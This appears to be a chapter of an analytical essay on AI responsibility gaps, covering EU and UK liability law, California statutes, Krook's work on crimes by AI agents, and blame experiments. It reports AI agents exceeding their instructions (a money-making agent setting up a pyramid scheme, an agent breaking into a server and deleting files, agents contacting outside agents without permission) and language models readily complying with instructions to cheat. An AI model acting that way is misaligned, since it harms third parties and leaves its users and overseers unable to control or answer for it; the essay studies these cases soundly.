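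### The defect nobody could have found

The directive's development risk defence is much more relevant to the dispute about responsibility gaps. A manufacturer doesn't have to pay if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge anyone could have obtained, so a company can't use the defence just because its own engineers were badly informed.

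It isn't obvious how this applies to a learning system. Suppose the robot mistook Elena for a display stand because of an unusual pattern on her coat. The manufacturer would say that no test could have covered every coat. Elena would reply that the defect was the system's general weakness on unusual images, which engineers have long known about. As with the forged invoice and the attack on Hugging Face, the answer depends on how precisely somebody had to foresee the problem, which the directive leaves to the courts to decide.

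Member states can also abolish the defence, within limits. Reed Smith report that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for everything except genetically engineered products. The same robot could therefore injure one person in Finland and another in Germany in the same way, and only the person in Finland might receive compensation. This is strong evidence that gaps in liability depend on what parliaments decide. It is much weaker evidence about blame, because the engineers did the same work in both cases and can't deserve more blame in one country than in the other.

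### Harms the directive leaves out

The European Union's directive compensates people for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not compensate companies. The recitals also exclude purely financial losses, invasions of privacy and discrimination, unless they result from a covered harm.

The directive leaves out most of the harms in the best-known cases. It wouldn't have helped Jake Moffatt recover the price of a ticket, and it wouldn't cover wrongful benefit demands as such. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about agents that handle money. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses the customer's money. ActuIA's example is JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

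Free software developed outside commercial activity is also exempt, though a company that builds it into a product can be liable for that product. A manufacturer isn't liable for a product that it has neither put on the market nor into service. This matters for AI agents because some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during tests. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing debate about who should be responsible for harm that a system causes before it goes on sale.

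Victims in these cases may still have a claim under contract law or national rules on fault. The exclusions only prevent them from using the new directive. Lawmakers chose these exclusions for ordinary reasons, such as limiting the number of lawsuits.

### The directive that Europe withdrew

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, on AI liability, to help people whose claims depended on fault. The Commission worried that because AI systems are complex, opaque and partly autonomous, victims might find it too difficult or expensive to identify the liable person and prove their case.

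Suppose a bank's AI system rejects a loan application because it treats the applicant's nationality as a risk. The product liability directive doesn't cover discrimination. Under the withdrawn proposal, the applicant could have asked a court to make the bank disclose evidence about the system. If she then proved that the bank had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could have presumed that this failure led to the rejection.

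She would still have had to prove that the bank was at fault. The proposal would therefore not have helped a victim of a system whose developers and users had all been careful. The Commission was mainly trying to help victims bring claims against people who were at fault but hard to find, although the proposal is sometimes cited as official recognition of a responsibility gap.

The Commission announced the withdrawal in February 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement on the proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, also links the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Neither reason implies that the problem of proof had gone away.

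Members of the European Parliament argued about this again in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability law that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, from the Swedish centre-right, replied that Europe already has a full set of rules in the AI Act. But the AI Act mostly sets duties for companies and penalties for breaking them. It gives injured people no right to compensation, although proof that a company broke a safety rule can help them win a product liability claim.

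### An excuse that California has ruled out

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. They may still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and how far other people were at fault.

If Elena had been shopping in Los Angeles, the supermarket couldn't have defended itself by saying that the robot acted on its own, but it could have said that nobody could have foreseen what the robot did. Judges may find it hard to separate these defences, since a machine's autonomy is often why nobody foresaw its behaviour. Matthias's argument relies on both claims. AB 316 bars only the first, which is why foreseeability remains so important in disputes such as California's case against OpenAI.

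The California statute is weak evidence that anyone had escaped liability in this way. Air Canada's argument about its chatbot, the best-known attempt at something similar, failed without any special law. California's legislators seem to have been guarding against a defence they expected companies to try.

Banning an excuse doesn't show that the excuse was a bad one. If a machine's autonomy did make it unfair to blame its user, AB 316 would make courts ignore a good excuse. Sparrow had the same worry about armies that punish an officer for what an autonomous weapon did. The statute alone therefore can't prove that there is no gap, though it does show that a legislature was willing to place the cost on developers and users.

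### Traffic offences without a driver

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn. The car had no driver, so they had nobody to ticket. This was a gap in the law as the police applied it, because a traffic ticket is written for the person who drove.

California passed AB 1777 in 2024. Since July 1, 2026, the law has allowed an officer who sees a driverless car commit a traffic violation to issue a notice to its manufacturer. The manufacturer must report the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which controls the company's operating permits. The notice doesn't carry a fine as an ordinary ticket does, so a human driver may still face a more immediate penalty for the same violation.

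This worked without any change to the cars. Everyone already knew which company had put the car on the road, and the law only lacked a way to address it. The episode shows that a driverless car can leave a legal rule with nobody to apply to, as people who think responsibility gaps already exist would expect, but not that nobody was morally responsible, since Waymo could have been asked to explain the U-turn from the start.

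Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for the way a car drives while it is driving itself. This is the Act's main protection, and it applies to cars that the government has authorised as able to drive safely and legally without a person watching the road. The person remains responsible for things like insurance, and she must take over when the car properly signals her to. A company, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the car behaves. It can be fined or lose its authorisation, and hiding or falsifying safety information can be a crime.

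Porter's Jacinta, whose car warned her too late, would be much better off under this law, because it requires warnings to give the user enough time to prepare to take over. Parliament has tried to prevent the car's occupant from becoming a moral crumple zone. The Act wouldn't protect someone like the Tesla driver in *Benavides*, because Autopilot required him to keep watching the road.

But the Act doesn't transfer the driver's guilt to the company. A human who kills someone by driving dangerously may go to prison, whereas if an authorised car drives the same way, the company faces the regulator, possibly without anyone being guilty of dangerous driving. That fits the third condition of Himmelreich's definition rather well, since a human who did the same thing would be responsible. Whether anyone is responsible for what the car did depends on the company's conduct. If it released bad software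 after poor tests, people can blame it, whatever the offence is called.

A 2018 Act makes the insurer compensate the victim first and then lets it recover the money from whoever is liable. The 2024 Act is not yet fully in force, and the government aims to complete the scheme in the second half of 2027. So far the 2024 Act shows what Parliament expects from self-driving cars, but nobody can yet say how well it works.

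### A crime without a criminal

Most serious offences require a guilty state of mind as well as a forbidden act. A machine can carry out the act, but current law doesn't treat machines as having such a state of mind. Krook (2026) argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an AI agent could therefore commit a crime of which no person is guilty.

In Krook's main example, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. It hires people through an online job platform to register a company and organise meetings, and none of them needs to know the whole plan. The user is shocked to discover this a few weeks later. The user didn't intend a crime, the developer didn't foresee one, and the workers thought they were doing ordinary jobs.

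Under English law, a person who plans a crime and uses someone innocent to carry it out is guilty of that crime. Krook recalls an old case in which Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She passed it to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder, but his wife was not, because she didn't know about the poison. In the pyramid scheme, the planner is software, so no person is guilty under this rule.

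Krook works through five situations and asks who would be liable in each.

| Situation | User | Developer | People the agent hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent goes beyond a lawful instruction | No | No | Depends on what they know |
| The user asks for a crime | Yes | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on what they know |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | Unlikely | Depends on what they know |
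| A group of users instructs the agent | Depends on their intent | Unlikely | Depends on what they know |
| Agents instruct other agents | Depends on the user's intent | Very unlikely | Depends on what they know |

The AI agent itself isn't liable in any of the five cases. Counting it as a fourth party gives twenty combinations of party and case, and Krook reports that the party is clearly liable in one, may be liable in ten and isn't liable in nine. These figures make the problem look larger than it is. Five of the nine are the agent, which no court could convict anyway. A crime also needs only one guilty person, so a case may have no gap even when most of the parties aren't liable.

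A crime goes unanswered only if everyone listed in a row escapes. That can happen in the first situation and perhaps in the last. In the third, the user may well be guilty, but the police can't find him, as Shambaugh couldn't find the operator of MJ Rathbun.

The first situation is the best test of whether a gap exists. One argument against a gap there is that prosecutors don't always need to prove intent. In English law, a person is reckless if she knows of a risk and unreasonably takes it, and recklessness is enough for some offences, such as criminal damage. A user who knew that her agent tended to break rules, gave it a credit card and ignored it for weeks might be reckless.

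This reply doesn't work for every offence. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, someone who recklessly damages a computer system commits the relevant offence only if she knew her act was unauthorised. Suppose she asks her agent to find out a competitor's prices, and it breaks into the competitor's server and deletes some files. She may have been reckless about what the agent would do, but she didn't know about the break-in. Fraud is similar because it requires dishonesty. Krook seems to have found a real gap here, which is awkward because agents have already broken into computers.

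A user can commit a negligence offence without having noticed the risk, because the court asks what a reasonable person would have noticed. But English law reserves serious negligence offences mostly for cases in which somebody dies, and even then the negligence must be gross. A developer who ignored clear signs that an agent gave lethal medical advice could face prosecution, but there is no general offence of negligently letting an agent commit fraud.

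The pyramid scheme is a poor example for Krook's purpose, at least in Britain. Since 2008, consumer law there has made it an offence for a trader to run such a scheme, without requiring proof of intent. The trader has a defence if he took all reasonable precautions. A court would have to decide whether the user counts as a trader who ran the scheme, but his surprise alone wouldn't be a defence.

Offences of recklessness, negligence and strict liability narrow the gap in criminal liability but don't close it. Two kinds of people still go unpunished. Some were careless in ways that no offence covers. They deserve blame, and a parliament could pass a law that covers them, so their cases aren't evidence of a responsibility gap. Others took every reasonable precaution. If the hired helpers were equally innocent, the case might be a responsibility gap, but only if someone ought to answer for the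 harm. Krook says that leaving such harm unpunished is unjust to the victim and removes the deterrent. Deterrence is a good reason to fine companies that sell unsafe agents, but it doesn't make a careful user guilty.

Krook's proposals include strict liability for risks that are common knowledge and new offences for people who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards. He compares a user with the keeper of a dangerous animal, who is liable for the harm it does even after taking care. He concedes that the comparison is weaker when an agent has never behaved dangerously before, because the user had no reason to think it dangerous.

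For developers, he points to an approach in Australian law that infers a company's state of mind from its systems and policies. In cases like OpenAI's, where different teams knew different facts, this could let a court treat the company as knowing something that no single employee had put together. The court would then have a defendant, though it might still be unable to say which person was to blame.

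### What a payment can't settle

Suppose Elena had died although the manufacturer, the supermarket and its staff had all been careful. Under a strict liability rule, her family could still receive compensation if the robot was defective, without having to show that anyone was at fault. The European Union's directive even allows member states to pay victims from special funds when nobody can be held liable.

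When someone causes serious harm, the victim's family might want more than money, because people tend to want a culprit to suffer for it. In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher argued that robots would create a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a harm but often no one deserves it. As robots do more of the work, they will cause more of the harm, but a robot isn't a fitting target for punishment. Danaher thinks its makers and owners often aren't either, because people deserve this kind of blame only if they had a guilty mind.

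Danaher feared that people would look for scapegoats, or lose trust in a legal system that refused to provide them. A strict criminal offence could make scapegoating worse. A court could convict a careful engineer, which might satisfy the victim's family, but the offence wouldn't make the engineer any more deserving of punishment. Danaher also saw that people who oppose retribution might welcome the gap as a chance to move away from it.

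His gap starts from what people want, so it is not quite the same as a responsibility gap. Elena's family may want to see somebody punished for an accident that no one could reasonably have prevented, but no statute can show that they are entitled to have someone to blame.

Danaher's first premise is easier to check, because experiments can test whether people look for someone to punish after a machine causes harm, and whom they choose.

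## Experiments and interviews on who is blamed and who accepts responsibility

Danaher's retribution gap arises when people want someone punished for a harm that a machine caused, but nobody deserves punishment. Experiments can test only whether people want someone punished. If most participants in a study blame a hospital for a patient's death, the result helps predict how the public would react to a real death, but the hospital may still have done everything right. Interviews are similarly limited, since an engineer who says that safety is another department's job reveals how she sees her duties but may be wrong about them.

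Such studies matter most to people who think that responsibility consists of blaming and similar practices. But on any theory of responsibility, they can help show whether machines already change whom people blame. If machines do, some people may now be escaping blame they deserve, or taking blame that belongs to others, even if there are no responsibility gaps.

### Blame for a bail decision

Some American judges consult a program called COMPAS when they decide whether to release a defendant on bail. It scores the risk that the defendant will commit a new offence or fail to appear in court. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, used 100 real cases from Broward County, Florida, to find out whom people hold responsible for such decisions. In one experiment, 200 participants read about a judge who followed advice from either an AI program or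 another human judge. In another, 194 participants read about decisions made by either the program or a human judge alone. Each participant read eight cases and rated statements on a scale from −3 to 3, such as that the program should justify its advice or compensate the people harmed.

Participants blamed the program about as much as the human and were about as willing to say that it should pay compensation, although a program has no assets to pay with. Yet they thought that the task was more the human's job, and that the human had more authority and more of the necessary skills. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame whatever they see as the cause of an outcome, and that participants saw the program and the human as equally strong causes.

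Blame ratings were similar, but blame and liability received the lowest ratings of all the kinds of responsibility in the study. Many participants may therefore not have wanted to blame any adviser or judge for what a defendant did after his release. The participants were also younger, better educated and more liberal than Americans in general.

Participants agreed most strongly that whoever gave the advice or made the decision should justify it, and they expected this of an AI judge as much as of a human one. This is good evidence that people want automated decisions to be justified, perhaps more than they want someone to blame. A program can print its reasons, but somebody at the court would have to reverse the decision if those reasons were bad.

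In the experiment on advice, participants rated only the adviser, not the judge who followed the advice, so the results can't show whether blaming the program reduced the blame placed on the judge.

### A driver and a car that both fail

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people to judge a driver and a car that share control. Participants read about crashes that each killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a standby driver to watch and step in if necessary. In the most relevant versions, one of the two was a person and the other was the car's software.

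In some versions, the main driver would have missed the pedestrian, but the standby driver swerved and hit him. Participants blamed whoever had swerved, whether person or software. In one study, the mistake added about 64 points of blame on a 100-point scale. In other versions, the main driver kept going towards the pedestrian and the standby driver did nothing, so both made a mistake. In all five studies, participants blamed the human more than the software in these cases.

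| Participants | What they read | Extra blame for the human, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 786 Americans online | A short description of the crash | 16.9 |
| 382 Americans online | A short description of the crash | 17.5 |
| 389 people online | A choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 375 people | A realistic newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 2,000 people, representative of the United States | A realistic newspaper article | 2.6 |

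The representative sample deserves the most weight, and there the difference shrinks to 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. It is statistically clear because the sample is large, but it would hardly matter in a courtroom.

When a fully automated car killed the pedestrian, participants gave the car or its maker an average of 75.6 points of blame. The average fell to 59.5 when the software made the same mistake but a person was supposed to be watching, and to 48.5 when the person was the main driver and the software was on standby. Adding a human to the car therefore took a good deal of blame off the machine and the company, as one would expect if the human serves as a moral crumple zone.

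Some of this reduction may be fair. A carmaker that can reasonably rely on an attentive driver has been less careless than one that puts nobody in the car. But if the carmaker knows that drivers soon stop paying attention, it shouldn't get much credit for relying on them. The participants read only a short account of each crash, so they had little basis for distinguishing these situations.

Awad and colleagues worried that juries would be too lenient with carmakers when a driver had also made a mistake, and suggested that federal safety rules might be needed to compensate. Consistent with the experiments, the Florida jury in 2025 assigned most of the fault to the driver, who was looking for his phone. But it also ordered Tesla to pay more than $200 million. Jurors hear evidence about what a company knew and how it advertised its product, and this may matter more than their first reaction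 to what happened.

The press can also influence whom people blame. After the first fatal Tesla Autopilot crash, in 2016, a rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film. Awad and colleagues report that investigators found no evidence for it.

### Less outrage at an algorithm

Discrimination by software may make people less angry than discrimination by a person. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies that tested this. Most of them were about a technology company that hires almost no women because female applicants get lower ratings than male ones. Half the participants read that a personnel specialist gave these ratings, and the other half read that a self-learning algorithm did.

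In the main comparison, with 770 participants, average outrage at the discrimination was 73 out of 100 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm, a small to medium difference of about 0.42 standard deviations. The researchers had enlarged the sample after the first 240 participants showed no significant difference, which can make a chance finding look real. But they announced the enlargement in advance, and they found the same pattern in five more experiments on race, age and gender. In the largest, with 1,503 people in Britain, the difference was 0.26 standard deviations.

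Participants were less angry mainly because they thought the algorithm was less prejudiced than the specialist. This seems reasonable, since a program that has learned a pattern from old data doesn't dislike anyone. In a sample of 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, the difference in anger was larger among those who said they knew more about AI.

Less outrage at the algorithm didn't necessarily mean the company escaped blame. In an experiment with 458 participants, Bigman and colleagues measured outrage at the company before and after revealing the discrimination.

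| Who screened the applications | Outrage at the company before | Outrage at the company after |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel specialist | 11.4 | 60.2 |
| Algorithm | 23.6 | 64.5 |

Participants disliked the use of an algorithm from the start. Their outrage then rose less than it did for the specialist, but the two companies ended up at about the same level. When other participants compared two such companies side by side, they judged the one with the algorithm slightly less harshly (54 against 60). In a further experiment, people were less likely to find a company legally liable if an algorithm had discriminated. The results suggest that a company may gain a small advantage by discriminating through software, but not that it can count on escaping blame.

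Participants' outrage also depended on who had made the algorithm. It was as high as for a human discriminator when they read that the programmers worked for a company known for treating women badly, and much lower when the company had been founded by women and paid men and women equally. But a company's reputation is weak evidence of how carefully it tested this program. The company founded by women might have skipped tests that the other one ran, so a reaction that depends so much on reputation is a poor guide to who deserves blame.

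Bigman and colleagues fear that weaker outrage will reduce collective action against discrimination. Fewer complaints and protests would probably lead to fewer investigations, so more people at fault would never be pursued. This risk is a reason to investigate algorithms without waiting for a scandal, but it isn't a responsibility gap, because the people at fault are still responsible.

### When a program gives its reasons

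Many guidelines call for AI systems that can explain their decisions, and some supporters hope this will help trace harm back to a responsible person. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations provided after a decision, such as which factor counted most, could make this harder. People judge one another partly by their reasons. If a program gives a reason for rejecting a job applicant, it may seem to have acted on that reason as a person would, and people may then blame the program and overlook its developers.

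Explanations could also shift blame onto the person a program has assessed. Suppose a bank's software shows a rejected applicant that her loan would have been approved with more collateral. This explanation is meant to help her get a different result next time. It also makes the refusal look preventable, which can give applicants a false sense of control, since they may have no collateral and have no say in how much the software requires.

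According to Lima and colleagues, a company could exploit both effects to hide its own part in a decision. Their earlier paper on bail gives an example that didn't involve an explainable system, in which Facebook attributed antisemitic categories on its advertising platform to its algorithm. The researchers prefer systems designed from the start to be simple enough for people to understand, because the design of such a system draws attention to its designers.

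Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) tested part of this prediction in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, using three experiments with 1,153 participants. In the hiring experiment, a company's AI system rejects a software developer called Taylor. It gives no reason, cites her lack of experience, or cites the fact that she is a woman. In the two hospital experiments, the system classifies Taylor as a patient who can wait, and eight hours later Taylor either gets medication from a doctor or dies. Participants rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the system, its developer, and the company or hospital using it deserved.

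An ordinary explanation did not change how much participants blamed any of the three. This counts equally against the prediction that explanations make people blame machines more and the hope that they lead people to a responsible human. A discriminatory explanation increased blame for the developer and, to a lesser extent, for the organisation using the system, but hardly affected blame for the system itself. When Taylor died, participants mostly put the extra blame on the hospital.

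The experiments don't settle the worry about loan applicants. Participants didn't rate how much Taylor was to blame, and none of the explanations told her what she could have done differently. Each explanation was also only one sentence in a story. A person who argues with a chatbot for ten minutes about why it refused her claim might come to see it as much more like someone who can be blamed.

### Whether blame for a machine leaves less for people

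The total amount of blame could be fixed, so that blaming one party leaves less for the others, or every party could be blamed in full. If the total is fixed, companies have a reason to present their systems as independent agents, because blaming the system would reduce the blame on the company.

Lima and colleagues examined the reasons that participants wrote down. Participants who stressed the machine's role gave it about 1.8 points more blame than others did. They also gave the developer about 0.3 points more, and they blamed the organisation using the system no less. Blaming the machine therefore didn't reduce the developer's blame in these data, and some participants may have regarded the machine and its developer as one.

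In one of the hospital experiments, though, participants who didn't mention humans in their reasons blamed the machine more and the people slightly less. Neither pattern is strong evidence of cause and effect. Some participants may be harsher and give both the machine and the people high scores, which would hide any trade-off between them.

The separate scales also make it easy to blame everyone. Suppose a participant gives the AI system 3 points, its developer 4 and the hospital 5. If she had to divide 100 percent of the blame in the same proportions, their shares would be 25, 33 and 42 percent. No court can make the system pay damages, so no one would pay for its quarter of the blame. If the court left the system off the verdict form, the developer and the hospital would share all the blame, at 44 and 56 percent. The Florida jury divided all the fault between Tesla and the driver, with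 no share for Autopilot. Legal procedure can therefore keep a machine from taking a share of the blame, even if many people would give it one.

Participants were clearer about who should prevent harm, and even those willing to blame a machine apparently expected humans to do this. In the hiring experiment, they rated the developer's and the company's responsibility for making sure the decision was correct at about 4 out of 6, and the system's at 2.7. The hospital experiments gave similar results.

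There is decent evidence that people blame the machine and its maker less when a human is in the car, and that they are less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm does it than when a person does. There is much less evidence that people who blame a machine go easier on the humans behind it. We also learn little from the experiments about the cases that matter most for responsibility gaps, because the stories don't establish that the developers and users took every reasonable precaution. A participant who blames the developer of a program that rejects women may reasonably be assuming that somebody failed to test it.

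### Cheating through a machine

A person can also use a machine to avoid feeling responsible. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with a game in which participants reported the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. An honest player would make 35 cents on average, and someone who reported ten sixes would make 60.

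Köbis and colleagues had some of their 597 participants report the die rolls themselves. The others had to let a machine report them, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it.

| How the participant reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By telling the machine which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| By choosing a set of examples for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
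| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In another experiment, with 801 participants, people could choose whether to use the machine. About half did, and their honesty followed the same pattern.

Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating more comfortable, because people can profit from a lie without explicitly asking for it. The figures fit this explanation, but the dial used to give these instructions exaggerates the contrast, because anyone who moved it even one notch away from full accuracy counted as partly dishonest. The main results held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead, so the scoring can't explain the whole effect. The word "profit" on the dial may also have made people think more about money.

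The results were less dramatic when participants gave instructions in ordinary language, as most people now do with AI agents. Köbis and colleagues had 390 participants write instructions for both a human and an AI agent. Participants reported that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked for more cheating from the AI than from the human.

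The agents responded very differently, however. When an instruction called for full cheating, about half of the human agents refused and reported honestly, even though this lost them money. The AI models overwhelmingly complied. Explicit prohibitions reduced compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all well behind those of late 2026, so the exact rates are out of date. The comparison still shows that a company loses a safeguard when it replaces staff with software, because an employee who refuses to falsify a report stops the wrong and may make her boss reconsider.

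None of this creates a gap in blame. A person who turns the dial to maximum profit has a fair idea of what will follow, and not having asked for the details doesn't excuse her. But her intention is harder to prove. In Krook's example, a user tells an agent to make him lots of money and is shocked to find that it has set up a pyramid scheme. The die experiments give a court some reason to ask whether such a user kept his instructions vague on purpose.

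People also hand decisions to AI when the outcome affects someone else. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), participants played economic games and could let a language model choose for them. They delegated at least 20 percent of decisions in every situation, and more than half of decisions about whether to trust another player. Delegating can protect a player from blame for a selfish choice, but it also saved participants from writing a justification, so we can't tell from these figures how many wanted to avoid blame. The two motives may be hard to separate at work, where decisions are often unpleasant because people have to justify them.

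### Agents without an owner

The die experiments mostly concern one cause of the active responsibility gap, people's lack of motivation to prevent harm. Interviews with people who oversee AI agents in large companies suggest that a lack of ability can be the bigger problem.

For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten specialists in AI governance, the work of setting and enforcing a company's rules for AI, and drew on a survey of 370 executives. Simple tools now let employees without technical training build their own agents, and some companies have thousands of them. The specialists worried that nobody was monitoring many of these agents and that some had no clear human owner who could switch them off. Almost all agreed that a company should start by listing its agents, including who owns each one and whether it is still active. This advice suggests that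 many companies don't have such a list.

Permissions complicate ownership, because an agent usually runs with the access rights of the employee who created it. A specialist in healthcare described how this can expose patient records. An employee who is allowed to see the records builds an agent and shares it with a colleague who isn't, and the colleague can then get the records through the agent. The creator may have been trying to help, and the colleague may not know where the agent's answers come from, so both could have an excuse if the records leaked. The company would have a much weaker excuse, because it decided that agents should inherit their creators' access.

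The specialists also feared chains in which a company's agent contacts an outside agent, which then contacts others without permission. They said regulators want to hold the company using an agent responsible, rather than the model's supplier. They added that this company may struggle in practice to have a human watch every agent and every decision.

In the survey, 80 percent of the executives rated automatic blocks on agents that break company policy as critical or highly critical, and 76 percent said the same of records that trace what an agent did and why. For human oversight of important decisions, Elsayed and Jones report only the share who chose "highly critical", which was 40 percent, so these figures don't show that executives care less about human oversight than about automatic blocks.

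This evidence is thin. Both authors work for Credo AI, which sells software for AI governance and has an interest in companies worrying about their agents. They don't explain how they chose the ten specialists or the executives, and they thank the company's own governance experts for their insights. The paper describes fears but doesn't count how many agents lack an owner or have caused harm. People whose job is to prevent trouble may be more anxious about it than their colleagues. Interviews with the employees who build the agents might have given a different picture, with many assuming that someone else is keeping watch.

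Still, the specialists' complaint is plausible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci gave the example of a manager who thought that limiting harm wasn't her job. These specialists accept that it is their job but say they lack the means to do it, because colleagues create agents faster than anyone can check them. If they are right, an active responsibility gap already exists in some companies. But that gap gives little support to the idea that nobody is to blame when an agent causes harm, since an executive who has heard this complaint and still lets the number of agents grow can hardly say that the harm was unforeseeable.

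Elsayed and Jones propose that every agent should have a card that names its owner and developer and lists its permissions, its connections and how independently it may act. This would help an injured customer or a worried manager find someone to ask. But being named on a card doesn't give the owner any control. Suppose a company lists one employee as the owner of 300 agents. Spending just ten minutes a week on each would take her 50 hours. If one of them deletes a customer's files, she will be the obvious person to blame, although the manager who assigned her 300 agents may deserve more of the blame.
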